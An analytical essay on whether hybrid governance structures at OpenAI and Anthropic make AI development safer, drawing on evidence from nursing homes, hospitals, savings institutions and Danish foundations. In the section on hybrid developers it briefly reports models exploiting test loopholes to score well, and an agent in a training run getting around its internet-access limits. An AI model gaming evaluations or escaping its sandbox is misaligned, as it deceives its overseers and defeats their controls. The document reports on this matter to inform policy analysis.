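In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling its products in Israeli-controlled territories. The decision led to lawsuits and a political backlash, and several American states' pension funds sold their investments in Unilever. Fried and Reiter say the conflict contributed to a loss of billions of dollars in Unilever's market value. Unilever then transferred rights that allowed the ice cream to remain on sale in Israel and the territories, against the board's wishes. The paper calls this outcome "double trouble" because investors lost money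 and the mission suffered.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. The attempt put investors' money at risk, and several prominent safety researchers later left the company. In their view, the directors made OpenAI less focused on safety than if they had done nothing.

Ben & Jerry's is an imperfect guide to Anthropic. Its board controlled only part of what the company did, and its owner kept the power to transfer sales rights. Anthropic has no parent company that could get around its board this way, so a determined board might be able to stop a product. Anthropic's mission is therefore less likely to fail than Ben & Jerry's, but its investors could lose more. Customers also disagree about the politics of refusing to sell in a disputed territory, whereas few would object in principle to holding back a dangerous model, though they might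 disagree sharply about whether it was dangerous.

The loss to Unilever is hard to measure, because one ice cream brand was a small part of a very large company. The lesson from OpenAI is also uncertain, because nobody knows what Altman would have done if the board had not fired him, and the safety researchers might have left anyway.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic handles the danger better than OpenAI because it has a "kill switch" that lets investors remove the guardians by supermajority vote. OpenAI's structure is harder to undo because a charity and its regulators are involved. They accept that guardians may do less for safety if investors can remove them.

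Fried and Reiter wrote before the October prospectus, which may have changed who can use the switch. If Mowshowitz has read the new terms correctly, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust without the public investors whom Fried and Reiter wanted to protect. Those investors would then depend on the founders to act for them. The founders own enough stock to care about the share price, but they are also the executives whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise.

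### Whether the override leaves the trust powerless

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, raised the opposite objection. Stockholders who can override the trust may never need to, because trustees who know they can lose their powers may avoid decisions that stockholders dislike. The site suspected that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, held enough stock to override the trust. It also argued that Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if the terms were strong.

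Some of these fears look weaker now. Amazon's and Google's Class N shares generally carry no votes, and the old charter excluded non-voting preferred stock from the override. The AI Lab Watch post found no major flaw in the charter and called that a small point in the trust's favour. A clause that lets the company and some stockholders "enforce" the trust had also looked like a loophole. The post cites an independent adviser who said such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, though this was unconfirmed.

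In November 2023, during OpenAI's board crisis, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. To the public, however, Anthropic presents the trust as strong enough to hold its directors to the mission. Both claims can be true only if the trustees have enough power to influence the company but not enough to bring it to the edge of collapse.

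Morley and colleagues defend this as a balance between commitment and flexibility. The override protects stockholders against trustees who misuse their position, and its threshold rose as the technology became more powerful. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to offer it as a model for others.

The threat of an override leaves trustees with some power but makes them more selective about using it. Suppose replacing two directors would prevent harm worth 10 but carry a 40% chance of an override, and the trust's later decisions are worth 30 to the public. The expected loss from acting is 12, so the trustees would do better to wait. If the harm were 100, they should act. Such a trust would let moderate harms pass and step in only for very large ones, which fits Anthropic's statement that the trust exists for extreme events.

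The result depends heavily on the chance of an override. At 80%, the trustees would ignore any harm below 24. They might also misjudge which harms are extreme, or wait too long for a worse case. The founders would have to explain publicly why they had disabled a safeguard they had advertised to customers, employees and governments. AI Lab Watch asked Anthropic for the exact terms on which others can change the trust and for a promise to announce any change, not for the trust to have as much power as possible.

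## What these forms did in other industries

OpenAI and Anthropic are too few and too young to show whether separating control from profit makes an organisation more careful, but older industries offer thousands of comparisons. Nonprofit and for-profit owners have run nursing homes, hospitals and savings institutions side by side for decades, and in Denmark foundations control some of the largest companies.

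None of these industries both risks a catastrophe for outsiders and needs as much capital as AI does. A careless nursing home mostly harms its own residents, and a brewery can grow on its own profits. Savings institutions are the closest match on safety, because their failures cost other people money.

Ownership is not assigned at random. A nonprofit nursing home may have fewer deaths because it admits healthier people or serves a richer town, so the most useful studies find some way to separate the effect of ownership from such differences.

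### Nursing homes

Nursing homes were Hansmann's main example of a business whose paying customers cannot protect themselves. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with data from 1965 to 2003. Every statistically significant difference favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The other 39 had mixed results.

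They then pooled the results for the four most common measures of quality. Nonprofit homes were about 11% ahead on the number or qualifications of their staff, and their residents had 9% lower odds of pressure ulcers, which are wounds from lying too long in one position. Nonprofits also seemed to restrain residents less and break fewer rules, but chance could explain both differences. The advantage is modest, and nearly all such studies are observational, so differences between the homes' residents could account for part of it.

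Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) dealt with that problem by using distance. Families tend to pick a nursing home nearby, and whether the nearest one is a nonprofit should have little to do with how ill the patient is. They studied American patients who entered a nursing home after a hospital stay between January 2004 and June 2005. Patients in nonprofit homes went back to hospital less often within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning. The method fails if healthier people tend to live near nonprofit homes, and the results apply only to patients whose choice of home depends on distance.

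The same pattern appears in recent data from Australia. Rahja, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality*, followed 205,079 people who entered a home between 2013 and 2018, and compared residents with similar ages, illnesses and past hospital use. The risk of death in the first year was 13% higher in for-profit than in nonprofit homes in the cities and 17% higher in the regions just outside them. In more remote areas there was no difference. Residents of the two kinds of home may still have differed in ways that were not recorded.

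Residents of government homes had fewer emergency hospital stays than those in nonprofit homes, but in the inner regions their risk of death was 20% higher. This may be because some residents who needed a hospital never got to one, though the data cannot settle this. In England public ownership looks better. *Resident funding and care home quality* reports that, compared with for-profit homes, local government homes were 2.18 times as likely to be rated Good or Outstanding by inspectors, and homes run by charities or similar bodies were 1.35 times as likely.

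*Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes* (Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues, 2015) found that for-profit homes did worse in five of six quality categories but charged about 10% less. *Where's the evidence?*, a review of economic studies, includes six that compared for-profit homes with others, and all six found that for-profit homes had the lowest costs. Both results fit the prison model, in which a private owner always has lower costs and may have lower quality.

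Contract failure theory predicts more specifically that for-profit nursing homes will provide worse care mainly where customers cannot observe it. *Asymmetric information, ownership and quality of care* (Chou, 2002) found a difference in quality between for-profit and nonprofit homes when customers knew less than the home about the care. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren, 2012) found that in Minnesota, where homes do not compete on price, for-profit homes had lower quality on several measures, especially those that residents and their families find hard to observe. This is better evidence for the theory than a general gap in quality, which could arise if nonprofit homes were in richer neighbourhoods, because a richer neighbourhood would probably improve the visible aspects of care too.

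### When the profit motive gets stronger

Private equity firms buy companies, largely with borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) examined what happened after such firms bought American nursing homes. Every home in the study was for-profit throughout, so it compares a stronger profit motive with an ordinary one, while nearly all the other evidence compares for-profit with nonprofit owners.

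The data cover 4.2 million short-stay patients and about 12,400 nursing homes from 2000 to 2017. Private equity firms bought 1,674 of those homes in 128 deals. In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, the death rate during the stay or the following 90 days rose by 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide some of the harm. When Gupta and colleagues used patients' distance from the homes to correct for this, the increase was 11%, or between one and two more deaths per 100 patients.

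The savings seem to have come from cutting the hours of nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, by 3% per patient. The homes hired more registered nurses for their sickest patients, whose care does not seem to have worsened, and the extra deaths were mostly among lower-risk patients. Interest payments more than tripled, while the homes' reported profit did not change. Quality fell most in homes with heavy debts and in those that relied more for income on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, which pays for care without observing it.

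Other studies have found weaker or mixed effects. Gupta and colleagues note that Huang and Bowblis, who also used distance to study five chains in Ohio, saw little sign of lower quality, although they did not look at deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased nurse availability where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they did not. *Care or Profit?*, a 2025 review of 12 studies by Orewa, Karabukayeva and colleagues, linked private equity to more violations, hospital stays and deaths, but also to improvements in some parts of care.

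The buyers also preferred large homes in cities. Gupta and colleagues warn that other homes might have benefited from a purchase, and that banning such deals could discourage people from building new homes.

Much of the difference between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes seems to come from the weaker claim on profit in nonprofits. The differences appear where a cut in quality is hard to see, and deaths rose when the profit motive became stronger. The studies cannot fully separate this effect from that of the kind of people who choose to run or work in a nonprofit home.

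As in those industries, the quality of an AI developer's work is hard to judge. The remedy there was a restriction on paying out profit, but OpenAI and Anthropic are both allowed to pay out all of theirs. The investors who could reclaim their money from OpenAI put it under the same kind of pressure that debt puts on a nursing home.

### Hospitals

Nonprofit ownership made much less difference when California's hospitals had a chance to earn more money. A federal programme paid them extra if they treated many poor patients, and they received several billion dollars in its first five years. *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) compared how public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals responded to this new incentive. The comparison avoids part of the selection problem because it does not assume that the hospitals were alike to begin with.

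The nonprofit hospitals responded to the money as strongly as the for-profit ones did, and he concluded that their managers were "no more altruistic". Public hospitals behaved differently because local governments tended to cut their own subsidies when a hospital's income rose. Almost none of the money went into additional care, according to *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, and the health of the poor did not improve. The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from one state and one programme. Hospitals that chase subsidies might still treat their patients more gently in ways that spending figures do not capture.

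The evidence used to suggest that hospital ownership made no difference to patients' health. *Hospital ownership and cost and quality of care* (2001) compared Medicare patients with four common conditions and found that survival, physical and mental functioning and living arrangements did not depend on who owned the hospital. Medicare paid more for patients who went to for-profit hospitals.

Conversions raised similar worries about cost. In *The Association between For-Profit Hospital Ownership and Increased Medicare Spending*, Silverman, Skinner and Fisher classified areas of the United States by who owned their hospitals in 1989, 1992 and 1995, when more hospitals were becoming for-profit. They found higher Medicare spending in areas where the hospitals were for-profit. Higher spending might reflect better treatment, unnecessary treatment or higher charges for the same treatment, so the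 result is weak evidence on whether conversion harmed anyone.

Ownership does seem to affect which services a hospital offers. In *Does Corporate Ownership Matter?*, Horwitz studied more than 30 services in urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2000 and found that each type of owner specialised according to how profitable the services were. Differences in the hospitals' aims explained this better than differences in their access to capital. This is compatible with Duggan's result, since a nonprofit hospital may keep a ward that loses money and still compete hard for a new subsidy.

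Newer research is less favorable to for-profit hospitals than the 2001 study. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found that 71% of nurses in for-profit hospitals said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% in nonprofit ones, even though the for-profit hospitals had much higher operating margins. For-profit hospitals were also smaller and less often in rural areas, which could account for some of the gap.

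The evidence on private equity in hospitals is also mixed. *Corporate Profits and the Health of Americans* cites a 25.4% rise in falls, infections and other harmful events among Medicare patients after private equity firms bought their hospitals. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* mentions other studies that found improvements, including fewer deaths among some Medicare patients.

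If patients in the older studies fared about equally well in all three types of hospital, the likely reasons lie outside ownership. Doctors in all three have similar training and can lose their licences, and the hospitals deal with the same insurers and regulators. AI developers face no checks as strong, since engineers don't need a licence to train a model. The finding about subsidies applies most directly to AI developers, because a nonprofit that depends on the same customers and investors as its rivals may pursue money as they do.

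### Savings institutions

American savings institutions, or thrifts, take deposits and lend mostly for housing. Shareholders hold the residual claim in a stock thrift, while in a mutual thrift it belongs to the depositors, who cannot sell it and rarely vote, so managers face little outside pressure. Because the government insures deposits up to a limit, the insurance fund bears most of the loss when a thrift fails. Of these industries, thrifts are therefore the closest comparison to a company that can harm outsiders.

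Suppose a thrift with $100 million of assets can take a gamble that is equally likely to add $10 million or lose $20 million. The gamble loses $5 million on average, so nobody should take it.

| The thrift's funding | Owners' stake without the gamble | Owners' average stake with the gamble | Insurer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million of deposits, $5 million from owners | $5 million | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
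| $75 million of deposits, $25 million from owners | $25 million | $20 million | None |

Owners with a thin cushion gain from the gamble because they can lose only $5 million and the insurer covers the rest, while owners with a thick cushion refuse because they would lose their own money. A mutual's manager has reason to refuse even when the cushion is thin, because she owns no stock and so gains little if the gamble succeeds, but loses her job if it fails.

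Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, studied thrifts from 1982 to 1988, during a crisis in which many collapsed. Profits varied more at stock thrifts than at mutuals. Thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership then invested more in risky assets, and their profits became more variable.

Comparing thrifts before and after conversion is useful because it follows the same institutions under both forms, but thrifts chose whether to convert. Regulators who lacked the money to close failing thrifts encouraged them to convert and bring in new capital, so some were already weak when they converted, and weak thrifts have the most to gain from taking large risks. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, cite work by Kroszner and Strahan showing that insolvent and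 nearly insolvent thrifts in this period paid dividends instead of rebuilding their capital.

Esty also closely compared two similar thrifts in *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997). One adopted a riskier strategy only after converting to stock ownership. The strategy eventually ruined it, though its controlling shareholders had received large payments. Two thrifts cannot prove a general rule, but the order of events is hard to explain by a preference for risk that predated the conversion.

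Balla and colleagues repeated the test on the housing boom and bust of the 2000s. They counted the failures up to 2013 among 1,160 thrifts that had less than $10 billion in assets at the end of 2006.

| Ownership in 2006 | Number of thrifts | Share that failed, 2007–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | 417 | 11.5% |
| Mutual, including hybrids | 743 | 2.3% |
| Hybrid mutuals with outside shareholders | 67 | 1.5% (one thrift) |

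Part of the gap in failure rates between stock and mutual thrifts comes from other differences, such as local house prices and how much capital the thrifts had. With those held at average values, a thrift had a 2.5% chance of failing, and treating every mutual as a stock thrift raised this by 1.9 percentage points. This adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because some of the differences it holds constant resulted from managers' choices. Loans to property developers were the only loans that predicted failure, and during the boom mutuals increased their share of these loans by about 1.8 percentage points less than stock thrifts did.

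Many stock thrifts had also disappeared before 2006, mostly through acquisitions. When Balla and colleagues corrected for this, mutuals no longer looked safer on a measure of distance from insolvency, but the difference in risky lending remained.

### The hybrid thrifts

The 67 hybrids are the closest match in this evidence to OpenAI's present structure. Since 1987 a mutual thrift has been able to create a holding company that its depositors own and that keeps a majority of the thrift's shares. Outside investors can buy the rest, so the thrift can raise capital without giving them control.

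Only one of the 67 hybrids failed, whereas about eight would have failed at the stock thrifts' rate. But the typical hybrid was larger and faster-growing than other mutuals, with less capital and more loans to developers. Compared with the typical stock thrift, it grew more slowly, had more capital and made fewer of those loans. Outside shareholders seem to have led the hybrids to take somewhat more risk, but without the stock thrifts' higher failure rate. With so few hybrids, a few more failures would change that impression.

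Balla and colleagues describe two ways in which a hybrid can become more like a stock thrift. The holding company usually gives up its own dividends so that more money goes to outside investors, which leaves less to protect future depositors. It can also pay managers in stock, so that they gain from gambles as other shareholders do.

Mutual thrifts were probably safer than stock thrifts mainly because their managers had little to gain from a gamble and could lose their jobs. This did not require especially kind managers. Limited access to capital also helped, because mutuals that could not sell shares kept larger capital cushions. Regulation mattered too, but it doesn't explain the difference, because mutual and stock thrifts followed the same rules. Thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that Congress later abolished, failed more often than others (7.2% against 2.8%),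 but that difference disappeared once Balla and colleagues accounted for the thrifts' other characteristics.

Frontier AI developers mostly lack this feature, because their executives and engineers own stock. Anthropic's trustees own none, but they don't run the company. The threat of losing their jobs may also restrain managers less at an AI developer, which might survive after its model harms strangers, than at a thrift, which closes if it gambles badly. Outside shareholders own only a minority of a hybrid thrift, whereas they owned 74% of OpenAI when its present structure began.

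Mutuals' caution had drawbacks, though economists disagree about how large they were. Research in the 1960s, when few thrifts failed, focused on overpaid managers and waste. According to Balla and colleagues, Mester found evidence that Californian mutuals were inefficient in 1982, but she found that by 1991, after a decade of deregulation, stock thrifts were on average less efficient than mutuals.

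### Danish companies that foundations own

Industrial foundations are nonprofits that own companies, such as the brewer Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a little over a quarter of the company's shares but about three-quarters of the votes, an arrangement much like the OpenAI Foundation's. Unlike the independent board at Ben & Jerry's, such a foundation has authority over the whole company and no parent that can overrule it.

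Standard theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) points to weak oversight and scarce capital, drawbacks they share with other nonprofits, but adds that an owner who never needs to sell can wait longer for research to pay off.

Foundation-owned companies have performed better than predicted. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than those with personal owners or widely spread shareholders. A later review, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), covers Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concludes that the model is financially sustainable and responsive to society but depends on a climate of good governance that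 "cannot be taken for granted".

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*, which uses Danish data, found that foundations keep their companies for longer than other owners do, and that these companies borrow less and replace their managers less often. Steen Thomsen was most struck by how long industrial foundations last. They survive five times as long as other types of company, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*.

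That figure probably makes foundation ownership look better than it is. Founders usually hand over companies that have already succeeded, and a foundation that rarely sells keeps its company out of the takeovers that end many others. A study of accounts cannot show whether a foundation strengthened its company or received one that was already strong. The Carlsberg Foundation has also funded a project, *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*, that will match foundation-owned companies around the world with similar family- and investor-owned ones. This should make the comparison fairer, but the funder has an interest in the result.

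The definition of a foundation-owned company also matters. A newer study by David Schroeder and Thomsen, described in Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022), includes any company whose largest owner is a foundation with at least 10% of the votes. Many such foundations would have far less control over their companies than OpenAI's foundation has over OpenAI.

The most important feature of the Danish companies seems to be a patient owner whom nobody can easily buy out. OpenAI and Anthropic share some of this, because the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust can appoint directors regardless of how much stock they own. But these studies measure profit, debt and survival, not harm to outsiders, and a company can be stable for a century while polluting a river. When managers stay for a long time, it can also be because nobody is willing to dismiss bad ones.

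The larger difference is financial. A typical Danish company of this kind borrows little and can grow at the rate its profits allow. Anthropic's spending commitments are several times its cash, so it must keep growing quickly or keep raising money from investors and lenders. Obligations to suppliers and creditors leave a patient owner less freedom to wait.

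## Whether hybrid developers have acted more safely

If hybrid ownership makes developers more careful, OpenAI and Anthropic should have given up more money or time for safety than Google, Meta and xAI. Independent graders rank the two hybrids highest on safety, and both made costly decisions in the name of safety in 2026. But there is little public evidence that a nonprofit board, safety committee or trust caused those decisions, and Meta, an ordinary company, made a similar one.

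### What independent graders found

The most thorough comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, against fixed standards. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The December scores below come from its previous *AI Safety Index* (2025).

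| Developer | Form | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.67 | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under a foundation | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | 2.08 | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | Ordinary company | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | Part of an ordinary company | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |

The hybrids came first and second both times. If legal form had no bearing on the ranking, two given companies would still take the top two of five places one time in ten. OpenAI scored only 0.27 higher than Google DeepMind, which scored 1.36 higher than xAI. The gap between ordinary companies is far larger than the gap between the best of them and OpenAI, so much of the variation must have other causes.

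The ranking is partly circular, because one of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Recalculating from the published letter grades without the governance area gives Anthropic about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1, Google DeepMind 2.0, Meta 1.0 and xAI 0.5. The order stays the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind nearly disappears.

The index also rewards openness, which is easier to observe than caution. The institute cannot check what companies tell it, and a company that publishes little scores badly even if it is cautious. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's survey. xAI failed to answer in 2026 for the first time, which may explain some of its fall.

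Results from tests of the models themselves are more mixed. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One measured how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, against 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models. But Google's newest models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they process. OpenAI's first place deserves some caution because Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee, although Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings.

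### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published rules for matching safeguards to what its models can do. The policy used to commit the company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, under which it would consider a pause depending partly on its competitors. The change required no sacrifice from Anthropic and freed it from a pause it might one day have had to make.

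One of the institute's reviewers thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments, so two hybrids and two ordinary companies moved in the same direction. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said in the institute's summary that companies had backed away from releasing new systems only when they had matching safety measures.

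There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that stops alone prevents little harm if a rival is close behind, and it loses customers and researchers to that rival. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them stops. A promise that depends on what competitors do is also weakest under intense competition, when a company is most tempted to cut its testing short.

According to Parallax, the trust gained its board majority only in April, so it could not have blocked the change through the board. There is no public sign that the trustees objected.

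### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic forfeited the contract. OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon over safety constraints but did not visibly resist its demands.

Anthropic's refusal did not cover all military work, and the company had sought defence work. The institute's reviewers criticised its military engagements, including a reported link to a deadly strike on a school. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system in that strike, but maintained that the use had stayed within the company's limits because a human made the final decision.

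The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute the two companies' responses to their legal forms in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). They call Anthropic a "socially oriented" company. Its purpose is safe AI and its trust takes no profit, so its leaders have to defend a controversial contract as good for that purpose. They call OpenAI an "income-generating" company since its 2025 restructuring. Its foundation can receive money from the business and spend it on curing diseases, so its leaders can defend the same contract by pointing to the charitable work it will fund.

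This mechanism is plausible, and it resembles the earlier problem of a foundation director who supports a harmful release because she thinks highly of her own grants. But Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they could defend a contract in the same way. The professors also published their explanation after the dispute and had only two companies to compare, so it still has to be tested on a case they did not already know.

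Andrew Muchin Goldblatt draws the opposite conclusion from the same episode. In the abstract on LexBlog, he argues that OpenAI had the most elaborate mission governance in the industry and did not visibly resist, while Anthropic had a thinner structure but a leader willing to risk the company's commercial survival. He credits the difference to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". However, a company that bargains hard in private can look compliant, so the lack of visible resistance is limited evidence. The trust also still lacked its majority in February, so the episode did not fully test Anthropic's structure.

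### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic reversed roles in August. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next model, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 14 August Anthropic said that the safeguards described in its report made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

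Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* called the slowdown one of the first times a developer had publicly held back a model over security. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an earlier pause, in which the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that previous tests had not caught.

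The measures OpenAI took in August had a limited effect on its work. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, and that extra monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the model use it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was delay, because they do not know when OpenAI had planned to release the model.

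OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. It said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). OpenAI thereby gave up sales of a finished or nearly finished product, though it had released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

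Anthropic and OpenAI may have differed less than their statements in mid-August suggested. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to present Meta as careful.

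| Decision in 2026 | What the company gave up | Known role of a foundation, committee or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic weakens its pause pledge (February) | Nothing | None; the trust had no board majority |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | The contract | None; the trust had no board majority |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | Two weeks of some training, longer for its largest run | None |
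| Anthropic halts some training and evaluations (August) | Several weeks of that work | None; the trust had elected three of six directors |
| OpenAI pauses more work (September) | Training and tool use for its top models | None |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales of that model | None |
| Meta delays a Muse model | An unknown amount of time | Meta has no such body |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) uses "we" for every decision about the model and does not name the Foundation's safety committee. The chief executive, Sam Altman, also used "we" when he announced the August pause on X. The committee had the authority to require the pause, and Kolter had testified in May about two earlier requests for delay, so it may have played a part in August too. Executives may also have paused because they expected the committee to object. Outsiders could not distinguish that kind of influence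 from a committee that never objects, because neither leaves a public trace.

There is even less evidence about Anthropic's trust. Directors chosen by the trust were a majority of the board for only a few weeks between April and May. All four of the company's decisions or statements considered here, including its August claim that it did not need to pause, fall outside that period.

### Four explanations

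Legal form may have caused this conduct, but so may the founders' convictions, commercial or legal self-interest, or pressure from governments and staff.

| Decision | Legal form | Founders' convictions | Self-interest | Governments and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon | Fits | Fits | Poor fit in the short run | The government pushed the other way |
| Anthropic weakens its pledge | Poor fit | Fits if the founders think staying at the frontier is safer | Fits | No clear pressure |
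| OpenAI pauses and withholds a model | Possible | Possible | Fits | Fits |
| Meta delays a model | Does not fit | Possible | Fits | Possible |

Self-interest explains more of the cases than any other motive. More incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face could bring lawsuits, drive away business customers and alarm investors before a stock market listing, so a selfish company would have had good reasons to pause. Meta had similar reasons. The Pentagon dispute is the clearest exception, although a refusal can also win over customers and researchers who dislike military work.

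Anthropic's growth makes the refusal look cheaper than it must have seemed at the time. Its revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. Together with the company's third-quarter figures, that implies about $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Nobody could have been sure of this growth in February, and a quarrel with the government might have cost the company far more than one contract.

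The founders' convictions are a weak explanation because they are consistent with nearly any decision. Within weeks, Anthropic both refused the Pentagon and dropped its pledge to pause. Someone who cares about safety and believes that a careful company must stay at the frontier could have made both choices, or the opposite ones. A leader's convictions can explain his decisions only if there is evidence for them other than the decisions themselves.

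Staff pressure probably helped to produce the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people who recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) notes that OpenAI also denied a Financial Times report that it had dissolved the team that evaluates catastrophic risks. Staff do not always get their way, though. The index's reviewers point to dissent over military contracts at Google DeepMind and to complaints of retaliation there.

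The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on Anthropic's model, but within days of the June release of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI limited the first version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request before launching the model publicly on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Someone who saw only the slower releases might credit the companies' boards with caution that officials had imposed. Officials made these requests because of what the models could do, and they could have made the same requests of an ordinary company.

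### Why so few companies cannot settle it

The nursing home studies compared thousands of homes and used patients' distance from them to help separate the effect of ownership from other causes. There are only about five leading American AI developers, and no similar method is available to isolate the effect of their legal form. Founders who worried about AI chose to start hybrids. They also wrote long safety policies, invited closer attention from regulators and attracted staff who shared their worry. If such a company acts carefully, it is hard to tell whether its legal form, founders, staff or regulators are the reason.

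Hybrids whose leaders do not care much about safety, and ordinary companies whose leaders do, would help to separate these causes. No clear example of the first kind exists yet. xAI might have become one, but it gave up its public-benefit status after about a year.

Google DeepMind is close to the second. Its founders tried and failed to get an independent legal structure inside Google. Its score of 2.01 is nearer to OpenAI's than to Meta's, which suggests that concerned founders can build fairly careful practices inside an ordinary company. But Google is also richer than the two hybrids and has more experience with regulators, and it is impossible to tell from one company whether the founders, the wealth or the lawyers made the difference.

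Comparing a company with its own past avoids some of these problems. Meta's score rose by 0.22 in half a year without any change of legal form, so the form cannot have caused that improvement. OpenAI's score hardly changed, but this is weak evidence about the effect of its profit cap, because the company lost the cap in October 2025, just before the first of the two scores, and the effects of a legal change may take years to appear.

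### Whether the form has slowed anyone down

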